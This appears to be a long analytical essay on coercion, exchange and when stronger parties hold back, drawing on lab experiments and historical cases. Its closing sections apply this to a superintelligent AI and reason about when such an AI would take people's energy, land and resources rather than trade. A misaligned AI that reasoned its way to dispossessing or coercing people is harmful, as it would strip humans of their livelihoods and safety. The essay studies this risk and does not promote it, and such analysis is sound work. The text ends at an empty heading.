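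Molm's most important result for the protection of the weak is that people coerced more, and more effectively, when she removed the risk of retaliation. They still wanted their partners' rewards, and punishment was useful to them only as a way to get those rewards. So at least part of the restraint in the earlier experiments came from fear of retaliation.

According to *Interpersonal Power*, Samuel Bacharach and Edward Lawler argued in 1981 that the stronger side becomes more likely to punish as its relative advantage grows, and less likely as the total power of the two sides grows. Their argument fits Molm's result about retaliation better than it fits her claim that having an advantage doesn't lead people to use it. *Does Aggression Deter or Invite Reciprocal Behavior* counts Molm's work among several laboratory studies in which coercive power deterred aggression, but notes that aggression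 can also provoke revenge and that the evidence is mixed.

People do not always show the restraint of the students in Molm's experiments. Nikiforakis, Oechssler and Shah (2012), in *Hierarchy, Coercion, and Exploitation*, paired a senior player with a junior one for a fixed number of periods and gave the senior player power to coerce. The senior players repeatedly tried to exploit the junior ones. This difference may be largely because the power to coerce came with the senior position, whereas Molm's students could punish each other.

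### Willer's three relations

The sociologist David Willer developed a theory that treats coercion and exchange as equally basic. It describes every relation in terms of "sanctions", acts that are good or bad for the person who receives them (Emanuelson 2013, *An Elementary Theory of Social Structure*). In exchange, each side does something good for the other. In coercion, one side gives up something good to avoid something bad. In conflict, each side harms the other.

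Baldwin wanted a single vocabulary for threats and trade. Emanuelson and Willer, in *External Threat as Coercion*, reject this and argue that coercion is not a kind of exchange. In both relations the parties would rather agree than not, but the relations differ in what happens if talks fail. A buyer and seller each keep what they had, while a coercer hurts the victim.

Elementary theory predicts the terms of an agreement from each side's "resistance" to it:

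Resistance = (best possible payoff − payoff from the deal) / (payoff from the deal − payoff with no deal)

The two sides settle where their resistance is equal. Suppose a DVD is worth $36 to a buyer and nothing to its seller, and both deal only in whole dollars. They agree on $18. If three buyers want the same DVD, only one can get it, so they outbid each other until the price reaches $35.

The same equation covers coercion. A victim holds ten counters, each worth a point to whoever has it. The coercer can destroy their value but has to pay one point to do so. The victim would rather lose everything than hand over all ten, so the coercer can hope for nine at most. If the victim hands over p counters:

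(9 − p) / (p + 1) = p / (10 − p)

This gives p = 4.5. Nash's theory of bargaining with threats gives the same figure, because the victim would lose 10 and the coercer 1 if they failed to agree.

### Five victims and one coercer

Willer tested such predictions with one coercer and five victims, who each received ten new counters every round. The coercer had two sanctions, each costing a point, and so could punish only two of the five.

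In one version, a sanction let the coercer confiscate everything the victim had, for a profit of up to nine points. The victims knew that the coercer gained by using both sanctions and would use them on those who offered least, so they tried to outbid each other. The other version differed only in that a sanction made the victim's counters worthless. The coercer lost a point by using it and gained nothing, so the coercer held back the sanctions and bargained.

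Emanuelson and Willer repeated the confiscation version with a computer program as the coercer. They also studied what they call indirect coercion, in which the threat comes from a third party, as when a shopkeeper pays the mafia for protection from local thugs. If the mafia is offering protection from itself, the coercion is direct. In the indirect experiment, the five students first negotiated payments to a protector. The protector then decided whether to spend a point or two on blocking an outsider, who otherwise confiscated the counters of up to two students.

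| Source of the threat | What happened to low offers | Who played the person being paid | Predicted payment | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coercer | Coercer could confiscate | A student | 9 | 8.41 |
| Coercer | Coercer confiscated | A program | 9 | 8.50 |
| Coercer | Coercer could destroy | A student | 4.5 | 5.39 |
| Outsider | Protector left the lowest offers exposed | A program | 9 | 8.45 |
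| Outsider | Protector chose whom to protect | A student | 5.3 | 4.02 |

In the two versions with a student as direct coercer, the victims kept about 1.6 out of ten counters when the coercer could take them, and about 4.6 when the coercer could only destroy them. The coercers wanted the counters equally in both versions, but in the second they could get them only if the victims handed them over.

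The bound on leverage fits this result quite well. Confiscated counters kept their full value, and the coercer gave up one point to take them, so a victim whom the coercer could reach had leverage of one counter and would have to send nine. The coercer could reach only two of the five victims, but competition made all five afraid of being among those two. Marx and Weber both observed that slave owners exploited their slaves most severely when new slaves were easy to get. Emanuelson and Willer suggest that cheap replacements made this kind of competition possible.

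The student coercers also behaved very differently from Molm's students. Their victims had no way to punish them. When the coercers could confiscate what the victims had, they extracted most of it. Even when they could only destroy it, they got more than half and gave nothing in return except a promise not to use that power. Needing the victims' cooperation made the coercers settle for less, but they still made threats.

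In the other confiscation experiments, programs applied pressure according to fixed rules, so the results show how victims respond to pressure but not whether people would apply it.

In the indirect version with students in every position, the victims paid less than the equation predicts. It predicts higher payments than under direct coercion, because the protector loses nothing if talks fail and has to recover the cost of blocking. Emanuelson and Willer offer two explanations but tested neither. A threat from outside may have seemed less real, or the students may have hoped to get away with a small payment because the person they were paying didn't control the punishment.

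Emanuelson and Willer say that indirect coercion contains no exchange. This seems too strong, because the students needed protection and the protector gave something up to provide it. In Emerson's terms, each side depended on the other, even though the students wanted protection only because of the danger.

A protector can therefore benefit from making the danger look worse. Emanuelson and Willer cite experiments by Barclay and Benard in which people of high rank exaggerated outside threats. They also mention two chiefdoms on the Pacific island of Futuna whose hostility benefited both chiefs. Hayden and Villeneuve, who studied the chiefdoms, doubted that the conflict was real, because it had stayed evenly balanced for hundreds of years.

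### What the students were not allowed to do

The worst thing a student in Molm's experiments could do to another was subtract a small sum of money. A student who wanted more couldn't take it from a partner, or lock the partner out of the experiment before the partner could retaliate. The experimenters supplied the "law and order" that Blau thought owners needed. The low rates of punishment therefore show that the prospect of losing rewards and being punished can restrain people who are roughly equal in their ability to hurt each other, but not that need alone would restrain someone who had nothing to fear.

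Willer's confiscation experiments come closer to real taking, but their rules probably made exploitation look easier and milder than it often is. The victims couldn't run away, hide their counters or join forces against the coercer. They also couldn't be hurt beyond the loss of ten points. The experimenters gave out new counters every round, so a coercer who took everything a victim had could take just as much the next time.

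## When does a party able to take hold back because of what it needs?

Outside the laboratory, a robbed farmer does not automatically get a new harvest. So a stronger party that will need grain again next year has a reason to leave the farmer some, even if nobody can punish it for taking everything.

How much this restraint helps the weaker party varies. The stronger party may only spare people, leaving them alive with enough to go on producing. It may pay them for what they supply. Or it may have to give them a say, so that it can't change the terms without their agreement. A dairy farmer spares his cows for years, but he doesn't pay them or give them a say in when he sends them to the butcher.

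### The bandit who settles down

The economist Mancur Olson got his main idea while reading about China in the 1920s. According to *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson 1993), warlords there taxed their territories heavily and kept much of the money. Yet most people under one of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, apparently preferred him to White Wolf, a bandit who robbed people and moved on. Olson wanted to explain why people would prefer a thief who stayed.

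Olson argues that a roving bandit has no reason to leave anything behind, since he won't be there to collect it later. People who expect such visits produce little, so there is soon little to steal. A bandit who controls a territory and keeps other thieves out can collect more over the years by taking only part of what people produce, because they then have a reason to work and save. He also forbids murder, because it reduces the number of people he can tax.

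How patient does he have to be? Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, which applies Olson's argument to AI, works out the condition. Suppose a village grows 10 sacks of grain a year. The ruler can plunder, which gets him S sacks this year and s in each later year, because the villagers stop growing much. Or he can tax, which gets him T every year. Let d be the value he puts today on a sack he will get next year, as a fraction of a sack in hand. A sack two years away is then worth d², and so on, and the two options are worth:

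- Taxing: T + dT + d²T + … = T / (1 − d)
- Plundering: S + ds + d²s + … = S + ds / (1 − d)

Taxing is at least as good when the first is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − d and rearranging gives:

d(S − s) ≥ S − T

The right side is the extra grain he gets this year by plundering. S − s, on the left, is how far his takings fall afterward. If S is 10, T is 6 and s is 2, the condition becomes 8d ≥ 4, so d must be at least 0.5. A ruler with a d of 0.9 values taxing at 60 sacks and plundering at 28. If his d is 0.3, taxing is worth about 8.6 sacks and plundering about 10.9, so he plunders.

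A ruler can also have a low d because he expects to lose power. If he values next year's grain at 90% of this year's but has only an even chance of still ruling, his d is 0.45, which is too low for him to hold back. Olson thought that people who shout "long live the king" therefore have good reason to mean it. A ruler who cares only about the coming year will seize anything worth more than the tax it would yield in that year. So subjects who make a ruler fear losing power, but don't remove him, may lead him to take more.

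The ruler's need for grain hardly matters here. If every sack becomes twice as valuable to him, both sides of the inequality double and he still needs a d of 0.5. What matters is how much the villagers would produce after being robbed:

| Sacks he could take each year after plundering (s) | Smallest d at which he taxes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.8 |
| 6 or more | None below 1 |

The villagers are safest if they would stop farming altogether if the ruler seized their crops. If he can force them to keep farming, he may take everything he can, even if he is very patient.

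Olson compared the settled bandit to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, rather than to a wolf. The ruler spares the villagers and leaves them 4 sacks out of 10, but only because taking more would eventually leave him with less. He protects them from other bandits and may provide public works, but he alone decides which ones. The villagers would gladly have an irrigation ditch that adds 8 sacks to the harvest, but he won't spend 6 sacks to build it, because his 60% share of the extra grain is only 4.8 sacks.

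An autocrat's subjects also can't count on his appetite having a limit, as the weak could in the jungle model. Olson pointed out that autocrats want armies, prestige and more territory as well as palaces. An autocrat can promise not to confiscate property, but nobody in the country is strong enough to hold him to it.

*Are stationary bandits better?* (2006), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, objects that Olson's settled bandit behaves much like a profit-maximizing business, while real ones included Stalin and Mao. Stalin's government took so much grain in 1932 and 1933 that millions of peasants starved, although it would need their harvests for years to come. Olson could reply that Stalin was impatient because he wanted to industrialize quickly. But if we judge rulers' patience only by their behavior, no ruler could count as evidence against the condition.

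### Leaving for a rival

People who can move to another ruler's territory have a protection besides their own ruler's patience. Suppose a neighboring ruler takes 3 sacks a year from each family, and a family that moves loses the equivalent of 1 sack a year. The first ruler can then take at most 4 before families start to leave. If both rulers want more families, they will repeatedly undercut each other, and the families will keep most of what they grow.

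German merchants in medieval Bruges had this kind of protection. In 1280 they moved their trade to nearby Aardenburg over complaints about Bruges, and they returned after Bruges offered better terms. Bruges could have seized the goods in their warehouses, but that would not have secured their trade in later years.

Being able to leave can thus protect people and get them better terms. But a family that can leave can still only choose between rulers, and it loses even that choice if the rulers agree to return each other's runaways.

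### Trading on credit with raiders

Staying away worked for the merchants because they could move and Bruges couldn't. *Trading with Bandits* (Leeson, 2007) studied the opposite situation. In the second half of the nineteenth century, caravans visited villages in the interior of west central Africa to get ivory, beeswax and wild rubber for sale on the coast. A typical caravan had 70 or 80 people. The traders controlled the supply of guns, and most of the villages had no defenses. A village could refuse to deal with a caravan that had robbed it, but the caravan could come back and rob it again.

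According to Leeson, the villagers protected themselves by keeping very little in stock. They left the rubber in the forest and the tusks on the elephants until a caravan had paid for them. The caravan then had to wait months or even years for its goods.

Some invented figures show why this could work. A caravan can earn 5 by staying away from a village or 8 by trading peacefully with it. Raiding would earn 12 if the village's stores are full, but only 2 after the cost of the journey if they are nearly empty. If the stores are full, the caravan raids. If they are nearly empty, it prefers trading to staying away, and staying away to raiding, provided it is patient enough to wait for the goods. Goods worth 8 when they arrive are worth 8d when the caravan pays for them, so trading is better than staying away only if d is above 0.625.

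The villagers had a reason to deliver because the caravan would be back. When one chief couldn't repay a trader named Hassani, Hassani took ten men and ten goats from him. The traders still backed the bargain with force, but now they used it to collect debts. They also had a reason to keep their debtors alive and to stop other caravans from robbing them. The traders couldn't easily take back what they had paid, because the villagers soon used up the goods, mostly cloth, alcohol and tobacco.

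These villagers were better off than Olson's taxpayers, because the traders paid them. The explorer Verney Lovett Cameron complained that people who already had plenty of cloth would sell him nothing, or asked more than he could afford. Leeson thinks competition among caravans explains such prices. A caravan with no competitors could have paid just enough to make the villagers slightly better off than if they produced only for themselves.

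Villages whose wealth was in livestock or slaves couldn't keep their stocks low. Their headmen demanded a payment before trade could begin. Suppose a raid on such a village is worth 6 to a caravan. If the caravan's d is 0.9, trading on credit is worth 7.2, so it will pay up to 1.2 to be allowed to trade. An impatient caravan will ignore the demand and rob the village. Leeson interprets the payments as a kind of insurance premium, with which peaceful traders covered some of the damage done by raiders.

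Raiders at sea also made contracts with people they could rob. Leeson and Nowrasteh, in *Was Privateering Plunder Efficient?*, describe how privateers, who had government licenses to capture enemy merchant ships, ransomed some of them back to their owners. If a ship was worth $10,000 to its owner but only $6,000 to a privateer who would have to get it safely to port and sell it, both did better with a ransom between those amounts. The owner still lost at least $6,000. The arrangement needed courts or some other way to enforce a contract between enemies, or a captain could sail home and refuse to pay.

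Leeson's evidence comes from about twenty European travelers, many of them traders themselves, so we have little evidence from the villagers. The travelers rarely mention credit from traders in the first half of the century, when slaves were a more important part of the trade. They mention it often later, when the traders mainly wanted ivory, rubber and wax. This fits Leeson's explanation, because a village can leave rubber in the forest but can't make its own people unavailable in the same way. It also fits a simpler explanation: gathering rubber takes months, and somebody has to finance it. On either explanation, credit did little for people whom the traders wanted as slaves.

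The caravans couldn't take rubber that was still in the forest because they were passing through. In the neighboring Congo Free State, the private colony of King Leopold II of Belgium, the men who wanted rubber stayed and had soldiers. They held women hostage until their husbands brought in enough, and soldiers killed or mutilated people in villages that fell short. The British consul Roger Casement described the system in a 1904 report. Goods that don't exist yet are safe only from someone who can take goods but can't force people to produce them.

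### Work that suffers under duress

Leopold's agents could put rubber on a scale, but careful work is harder to force. One reason Fenoaltea gives is that strong emotion helps people with physical tasks more than with mental ones. He cites a claim that at most a quarter of soldiers under attack manage to fire their rifles. (The figure resembles one made famous by the American army historian S. L. A. Marshall, whose methods other historians have since questioned.)

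If Fenoaltea is right, owners should use threats in the fields and rewards in the workshop, and should free careful workers more often. The silver mines of Potosí, in what is now Bolivia, fit this quite well. In the late colonial period, forced laborers carried and ground the ore, while the skilled men who cut it from the rock were free. Enslaved miners in the Colombian Chocó gained their freedom unusually often, which also fits, because they separated gold from river deposits and Fenoaltea counted this as careful work. On American plantations, an ordinary field slave had little chance of buying his freedom.

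Some cases only seem to support the theory. John McDonogh, a Louisiana businessman, let enslaved builders and mechanics buy their freedom, as we would expect from the theory. But he turned down $5,000 for one man whom he was letting buy his own freedom for $600. Fenoaltea concluded that charity was at least part of McDonogh's motive.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky offer another reason why coercion might be rare in careful work. Such work may require skills useful only to one employer, and in their model, coerced workers have reason to avoid learning those skills and may even gain by sabotaging the employer's equipment. An employer who needs highly specialized workers therefore has less to gain from coercion.

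Their model explains how coerced workers can be fairly well paid and still badly off. Suppose a free job pays 12 and the effort is a burden of 2, so the job is worth 10 to the worker. If the employer can inflict harm of 6 on a worker who refuses, he need only offer a job worth 4. He might pay 9, three quarters of the free wage, for work that is a burden of 5, which leaves the worker with 4 instead of 10.

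The model also predicts that coerced workers work harder, sometimes so hard that the extra output is worth less than the extra effort. The employer's gain from coercion is always smaller than the worker's loss. A coerced worker is better off under a less productive employer, because a more productive one has more reason to coerce.

People sometimes resist this treatment even when resisting leaves them worse off. In an experiment by Nikiforakis and colleagues, a senior player suggested how hard a junior one should work on a scale from 0 to 10. At 3, each earned 18 points, and every further step moved 2 points from the junior player to the senior one. The senior player could then punish disobedience, spending 0.2 points for each point removed from the junior player. When the junior players could see what the senior ones earned, they disobeyed, and the senior players failed to exploit them despite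 a good deal of punishment. When the junior players couldn't see those earnings, the senior players got slightly more than a fair amount of work. But the most a junior player could lose in a round was that round's earnings, and employers who use forced labor can threaten far worse.

### Engineers in Soviet prisons

Force doesn't always ruin careful work. Designing an aircraft takes about as much care as any job, and the Soviet government more than once got good aircraft from designers it had jailed.

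Nikolai Polikarpov and Dmitry Grigorovich designed the I-5 fighter as prisoners around 1930. In October 1937 the secret police arrested Andrei Tupolev, the country's best-known aircraft designer, and later put him to work in a prison design bureau. Leonid Kerber, an engineer imprisoned with him, recalled that the police asked Tupolev to list the specialists he needed. He tried to name only people who were already prisoners, because he feared the police would arrest anyone else on the list.

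His team designed the bomber that became the Tu-2, which first flew in January 1941. Another team in the same prison system, under Vladimir Petlyakov, designed the aircraft that became the Pe-2. Soviet factories built more than 11,000 Pe-2s.

The police used rewards as well as threats. The engineers had better food and beds than prisoners in the labor camps, and they could hope that a successful aircraft would win their release. The police freed Petlyakov in 1940 and Tupolev in 1941, after the German invasion. Test pilots could also find out whether a design was any good, so doing bad work on purpose was risky. Many of the engineers presumably cared about aircraft, and about their country as war approached, whatever they thought of their jailers.

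We don't know what the same people would have designed if they had been free, but the arrests did damage. In January 1938 the state shot Georgy Langemak, who had helped develop the rockets that Katyusha launchers fired during the war. The loss under duress may have been large, but it didn't stop the government from jailing or killing people it needed.

Being needed did help some of them once they were prisoners. Sergei Korolev, who later led the Soviet space program, fell badly ill in a gold-mining camp in Kolyma before he joined Tupolev's team in 1940. The engineers also had some say about the aircraft. By Kerber's account, Tupolev persuaded the police chief, Lavrentiy Beria, to put off a four-engined dive bomber and let him build a twin-engined one first, but he had no such influence over when he would be released.

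### Scarce peasants become serfs

Being hard to replace did not keep Soviet engineers free, and it may have been part of the reason Russian peasants lost their freedom. In *The Causes of Slavery*, an early version of his well-known article, Domar (1969) started from an account of how serfdom arose in Russia.

From the late fifteenth century, the government in Moscow fought long wars and couldn't pay its soldiers from taxes. Instead, it gave them land and expected them to live off the peasants' work. But land was plentiful and peasants were few, especially after Moscow began conquering the Volga region in 1552, which opened up better soil in the east. Rich landowners lured peasants away from the soldiers by offering them privileges and protection. The soldiers wanted the government to stop this, and over the century after 1550 it gradually turned the free peasants into serfs by taking away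 their right to move.

Suppose a family can grow 10 sacks on free land and needs 4 to survive. A landowner who wants to hire the family has to offer it about 10, which leaves him nothing. If he can stop the family from leaving, he can take up to 6. Domar concluded that free land, free peasants and landowners who don't work can't all exist together, though any two of them can.

By contrast, when there are so many people that a free worker earns little more than he needs to survive, an owner would gain little by enslaving him. Domar expected slaves in such a society to become free "provided they stay poor." Olson similarly thought that hunter-gatherers rarely kept slaves because captives produced too little beyond their own needs to make guarding them worthwhile.

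Domar didn't claim that scarce labor is enough to produce serfdom. The American North had plenty of land and mostly free farmers, because the government didn't create a class of landlords there. He also had no good economic explanation for why serfdom didn't return to England after the Black Death, but he suggested that landowners were divided, since those who had lost the most peasants wanted to attract peasants from other estates. Advantage (2018), a University of Warwick magazine, reports that his hypothesis set off a long debate and that critics largely dismissed it. But Russia's case is enough to show that people can be scarce and badly needed and still lose their freedom once the strong can stop them from leaving.

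### Where a say comes from

Olson argued that those who overthrow a ruler usually take his place. He expected them to share power only when no group is strong enough to defeat the rest and the groups live too mixed together for each to rule its own territory. He didn't think rulers give people a say because those people are productive. Nor did he think people win a say because they suffer, since each person has little to gain by joining a revolt and much to lose.

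His main example is England in 1689. After decades of conflict, the victorious groups agreed on a Parliament that included them all, and on independent courts and a Bill of Rights as insurance against one another. They agreed to share power mainly because none of them could impose its will on the others. Mutual need also had a part, since people in every group could gain from reliable contracts with people in the others.

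Giving people a say is valuable even if they are as selfish as an autocrat. Suppose an autocrat takes a third of all income in taxes, and collecting another dollar would shrink the country's income by $3. He would lose a dollar of his existing revenue for the dollar he gained, so he has no reason to raise taxes further. A ruling majority that collected the same share in taxes, but also earned a third of the country's income from its own work, would lose another dollar in earnings, so it would have stopped at a lower tax rate.

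Olson thought that other groups later won the vote because people who already had it profited from dealing with them and would have found it hard to suppress them. This is the best case for the view that being needed can give a group a say in government, but it depends on both conditions. Russian landowners also profited from their peasants, but they had a government willing to hold the peasants down.

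## Do gains from trade give a superintelligent AI reason to deal with people?

English voters had two reasons to share the vote. They profited from dealing with other groups, and those groups would have been hard to suppress. A superintelligent AI, one far more capable than people at nearly everything, including getting its way by force, might have only the first reason. Some people hope that this would be enough, citing the theory of comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo set out in 1817. The theory shows that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything.

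### Hamburgers and cat videos

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong explains the idea in his post *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* with these invented figures:

| Producer | Energy to make a hamburger | Energy to make a cat video |
|---|---|---|
| You | 10,000 joules | 10,000 joules |
| The AI | 5 joules | 20 joules |

The AI is far better than you at making both hamburgers and cat videos. But making a video takes the AI as much energy as making four hamburgers, while it takes you only as much as making one. You both gain if the AI gives you more than one but fewer than four hamburgers for a video. If you make a video and trade it for two hamburgers, you use 10,000 joules to get them instead of 20,000, and the AI uses 10 joules to get the video instead of 20.

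Economists who are hopeful about AI and jobs argue the same way. Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024, reposted with clarifications in 2026), by the economist Noah Smith, gives the example of a medical appointment. Suppose an hour with an AI doctor is worth $1,000 and an hour with a human doctor is worth $200. If the computing power the AI needs for that hour could instead do $2,000 worth of electrical engineering, using it on the patient wastes $1,000, so the human should see the patient. Critics told Smith that he had underestimated how cheap computing would become. He answered that a richer society will also find more valuable uses for it, so the AI will always have something better to do than its least valuable work.

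### The option Ricardo left out

Ricardo compared trading with being left alone. An AI that can use force can also take what people have. In Armstrong's example, buying a video from you saves the AI 10 joules, but taking the 10,000 joules you would have used to make it lets the AI make 500 videos.

*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* makes the assumption explicit. A country that dislikes the terms of trade can refuse them and go on making its own cloth and wine, so an offer to trade can't make it worse off. The post then imagines that England's dictator has conquered Portugal. He should still give each country the work it is relatively good at, because that produces the most cloth and wine, but he decides whether the Portuguese get any of it. Ricardo's reasoning about who should do what still applies after the conquest, but the Portuguese are no longer assured of a benefit because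 they can't refuse the dictator's terms.

Armstrong also asks how likely success would have to be before the AI tried to take your energy. Suppose you can make a hundred videos a day and the world will last for only one day. You have a million joules, enough for the AI to make 50,000 videos, and Armstrong concludes that it would try even with one chance in 50,000 of succeeding. An attempt at those odds would gain it one video on average, so he must be assuming that the AI loses almost nothing if it fails. If failure ended the trade, the AI would lose the 1,000 joules it saves by buying your hundred videos, and it would need about one chance in a thousand of succeeding. If you could also retaliate by destroying a million joules of its energy, it would need slightly better than an even chance. Retaliation is therefore a much stronger deterrent than the loss of your trade, which hardly deters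 the AI.

Armstrong concludes that comparative advantage will lead an AI to trade with people who already have some guarantee of their safety, but does not make them any safer. Smith's essay is compatible with this. He assumed that people own the AIs, and one of his worries was an AI that successfully demanded to own its means of production.

### A better partner from the same materials

An AI might want people's work as well as their energy. But in their survey of the risks of advanced AI, Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy point out that wanting their work protects people only if the AI is unable or unwilling to get rid of them and trade with something better. People do something similar when they clear a forest to build houses.

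In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky applies the point to sunlight. A superintelligence that collected all the Sun's energy would have to give up about one part in 2.2 billion to leave Earth its share. The same fraction of the French businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77. You can't get $77 from Arnault by selling him an Oreo, even if he would get $77 worth of enjoyment from it, because he can buy one for less elsewhere. To trade for their sunlight, people would have to use it to make something that the superintelligence valued more than whatever it could make with the same light, and Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if they could.

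The Oreo problem fits Emerson's theory, in which people depend less on a supplier when they have alternatives. But replacement by force is harsher than replacement in a market. An engineer whose firm replaces her keeps her house and can look for another job, but the AI in Sotala and Yampolskiy's objection replaces people to use the resources they live on.

*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* argues that even if people turned out to be the best possible users of their sunlight, a superintelligence able to take what it likes could probably force them to produce. Russian peasants were forced to work when their labor was scarce. The argument is less convincing for work that people do worse under duress, but that exception matters only if the superintelligence needs careful human work and has no machine that does it nearly as well.

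### Horses and the price of hay

Even an AI that never took anything might pay people too little to live on. Britain had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924. The economic historian Gregory Clark observed that there was always a wage at which all of them could have kept working, but it was too low to pay for their feed. Yudkowsky makes the same objection to the usual arithmetic of comparative advantage, which assumes that every worker survives.

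Horses had benefited from earlier machines. The historian Matthew Lowenstein says in *The Obsolescence of the Horse* that people expected canals, railways and even bicycles to replace them. Railways did replace horses on long journeys, but they brought so many more passengers and goods that demand for horses rose more on short journeys than it fell on long ones. The number of horses, ponies and donkeys in the United States passed 25 million around 1920. Then cars, trucks and tractors took over nearly all their work, and by 1970 about 3 million were left. People were fond of horses, but not enough to keep setting aside so much land to feed them. Lowenstein's history weakens the argument that workers will be fine because earlier technology was good for them, although it doesn't show where the turning point for people would be.

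The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok argues in *What About The Horses?* (2025) that people are in a better position than horses were. An engine beat a horse by roughly the same factor at hauling and at plowing, which left the horse with nothing to specialize in. An AI might do the work of a thousand software engineers but of only two economists. In that case, having more AIs would raise the amount people can produce, because each side could do what it is relatively good at. People, unlike horses, can also use new technology. Tabarrok also argues that people will own the AIs and will spend some of the profits on things that other people make.

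He admits this is not a mathematical proof. Producing more doesn't guarantee higher pay, because the price of what people make could fall faster than their output rises. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage*, a 2026 reply to a hopeful essay by David Oks, objects that writers often use a correct statement about production to support a prediction about welfare. It raises the questions of who will own the systems and how much bargaining power workers will have, which the theory doesn't address.

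What people own matters because a family with its own farm can refuse a wage that won't feed it, while a family that has to buy its food can't. An AI might also outbid that second family for the land and energy needed to grow its food. Smith takes this danger seriously and thinks comparative advantage protects workers when something limits the amount of AI without also limiting people. Computing power could be such a limit, since AI needs it and human brains don't, but energy is not, because both need it. He hopes that the rising cost of chip factories, which by one rule of thumb doubles every four years, will keep AI from using up all the energy. In the 2026 version he also recommends legal limits on how much land and energy data centers can use.

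Such laws could restrain companies, but they would restrain a superintelligent AI only if somebody could enforce them. An AI might also get people's property without breaking any law. Sotala and Yampolskiy suggest that it could talk people into one bad deal after another, or sell them something addictive.

### Would we trade with ants?

People who doubt that an AI would trade with us often say that we don't trade with ants. In *We don't trade with ants*, the AI researcher Katja Grace (2023) thinks this is because we can't tell ants what we want, or that we would give them something in return. Ants could do plenty of things that we would trade for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes or finding leaks behind walls, and we can't take these services by force.

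Grace estimates the terms of a possible trade with ants. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 in sugar, and perhaps $5 would be enough to lure them away from foraging. Colonies of meat ants take weeks to strip a carcass. If a colony needs three weeks for a 1.5-kilogram bandicoot, a small Australian marsupial, it moves about 70 grams a day. Grace guesses that this is more than the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria, so the ants could keep the floor clean for $5 a day, while a human cleaner charges about $35 an hour. We can't make this trade because we can't talk to ants, but an AI could talk to us, so that obstacle wouldn't prevent trade between people and AI.

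Grace's argument works well against the view that weakness alone makes trade impossible, but it is less reassuring about AI. Ants can get into places we can't, whereas she accepts that AI systems will probably eventually be able to do everything people do. She thinks they may become very powerful before then, in which case people could have "a bunch of niche uses for a while."

The possibility of force also changes one of her proposed deals. If we could tell the ants in our kitchen to leave, she writes, we might give them a plate of honey in the garden, or just not kill them. The second offer is a threat to kill them if they stay. Even under the first, the ants could get nothing worth more to us than the cost and trouble of poisoning them, plus whatever we would lose if they were dead. Being easy to talk to would save the ants from being killed needlessly, but it wouldn't get them a share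 of the kitchen.

Communication also makes coercion possible. As Schelling argued, a threat works only if the victim understands what the coercer wants. We can't order ants to clean a pipe any more than we can hire them to do it. An AI that could explain a job offer to people could also explain a threat.

### Furs and land

The European conquest of North America is the usual historical example of a stronger party that took what it wanted. Yudkowsky points out that the labor of Native Americans was not necessarily worth more to Europeans than the land they lived on. Others object that the two sides traded furs, deerskins and other goods for centuries, and that Native American shell beads were at times legal currency in Massachusetts. Both are right, because Europeans traded for goods such as furs but ended up taking the land.

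The economic historians Carlos and Lewis report that in the 1720s York Factory, a single fur-trading post on Hudson Bay, took in an average of about 35,000 beaver skins a year. European hatters made the beaver wool into felt, and England exported some 21 million beaver and felt hats in the seventy years before 1770. Good pelts came only from places with severe winters. The Hudson's Bay Company stayed at its coastal posts and waited for Native trappers and middlemen to bring furs, while French traders went inland to buy them. It would have been very difficult to force trappers scattered across so much territory to work, and trappers who disliked one buyer's terms could sometimes sell to the other.

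Farther south, around the Great Lakes, neither Europeans nor Native peoples could impose their will on the other side. In *The Middle Ground*, the historian Richard White (1991) describes how the two sides built up shared customs between 1650 and 1815, partly by misunderstanding each other in useful ways. In a later preface, he wrote that such an arrangement needs a rough balance of power and the inability of either side to gather enough force to compel the other, as well as mutual need. The historian Philip Deloria (2006), in *What Is the Middle Ground Anyway*, stresses White's remark that whites "could neither dictate to Indians nor ignore them."

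The British tested these conditions after defeating the French. With no rival to worry about, their commander cut back the gifts that had kept the alliances going. In 1763 warriors from many nations, the Ottawa leader Pontiac among them, went to war and captured eight British forts. The British then returned to diplomacy and gifts. They had wanted furs before the war too, but that had not been enough to keep them to the old terms. White's account ends with the War of 1812, after which the United States had much less reason to fear that Native nations would join a European enemy.

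Settlers wanted land, and once they had it they didn't need its former owners to do anything. Carlos and colleagues compared counties across the United States and found that land passed out of Indigenous hands sooner where more settlers lived in neighboring counties, though this doesn't necessarily mean the payment for each acre was worse. In 1862 Congress authorized a transcontinental railroad across land that Indigenous nations still owned, and promised to end their title "as rapidly as may be." In 1871 it stopped making treaties with them.

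The American Fur Company was buying furs along the Mississippi in the same decades that the government was forcing Native nations to move west of it. A trapper could be a valued supplier and still lose his home, because the traders who needed his furs could not, or would not, stop the people who wanted his land. An AI that profited from trading with people would have both interests itself. It could keep buying whatever only people could provide and take everything else, unless the taking disrupted the trade.

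Force also became easier to use for those who wanted the land. According to Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*, Anderson and McChesney connect the shift from treaties to battles with the standing army that grew out of the Mexican War of the 1840s. Before then, settlers usually had to fight for land themselves or rely on a local militia, which gave them a reason to seek a peaceful solution. The timing fits, since battles outnumbered treaties only after 1840, but by then settlers were also moving into different territory and meeting different nations.

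### Why countries usually trade

Strong countries today mostly buy from weak ones instead of invading them. Armstrong's explanation is that much of a country's wealth lies in its people and infrastructure, which an invader would have to win over or rebuild. War would also damage the invader, and a government that wanted to invade a friendly country would struggle to persuade its own public. Governments also rarely plan far enough ahead to count gains that are centuries away.

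All of these increase the losses from using force or make its rewards uncertain, but a superintelligent AI might not face them. It might have no public to persuade. It might also be far more patient, and patience doesn't always favor restraint. A patient bandit spares farmers because he will need their next harvest, but a patient AI that could do without people would suffer the losses of a conflict once and then have their land and energy permanently.

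## Which limits on taking could hold for a superintelligent AI?

The economist Henry Thompson thinks that even a superintelligent AI with no concern for people would probably leave them something. In his example, the AI's goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, which requires zinc that people own. Thompson first assumes that people can punish the AI, then weakens their position step by step to see when the AI would take everything.

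### Thompson's four cases

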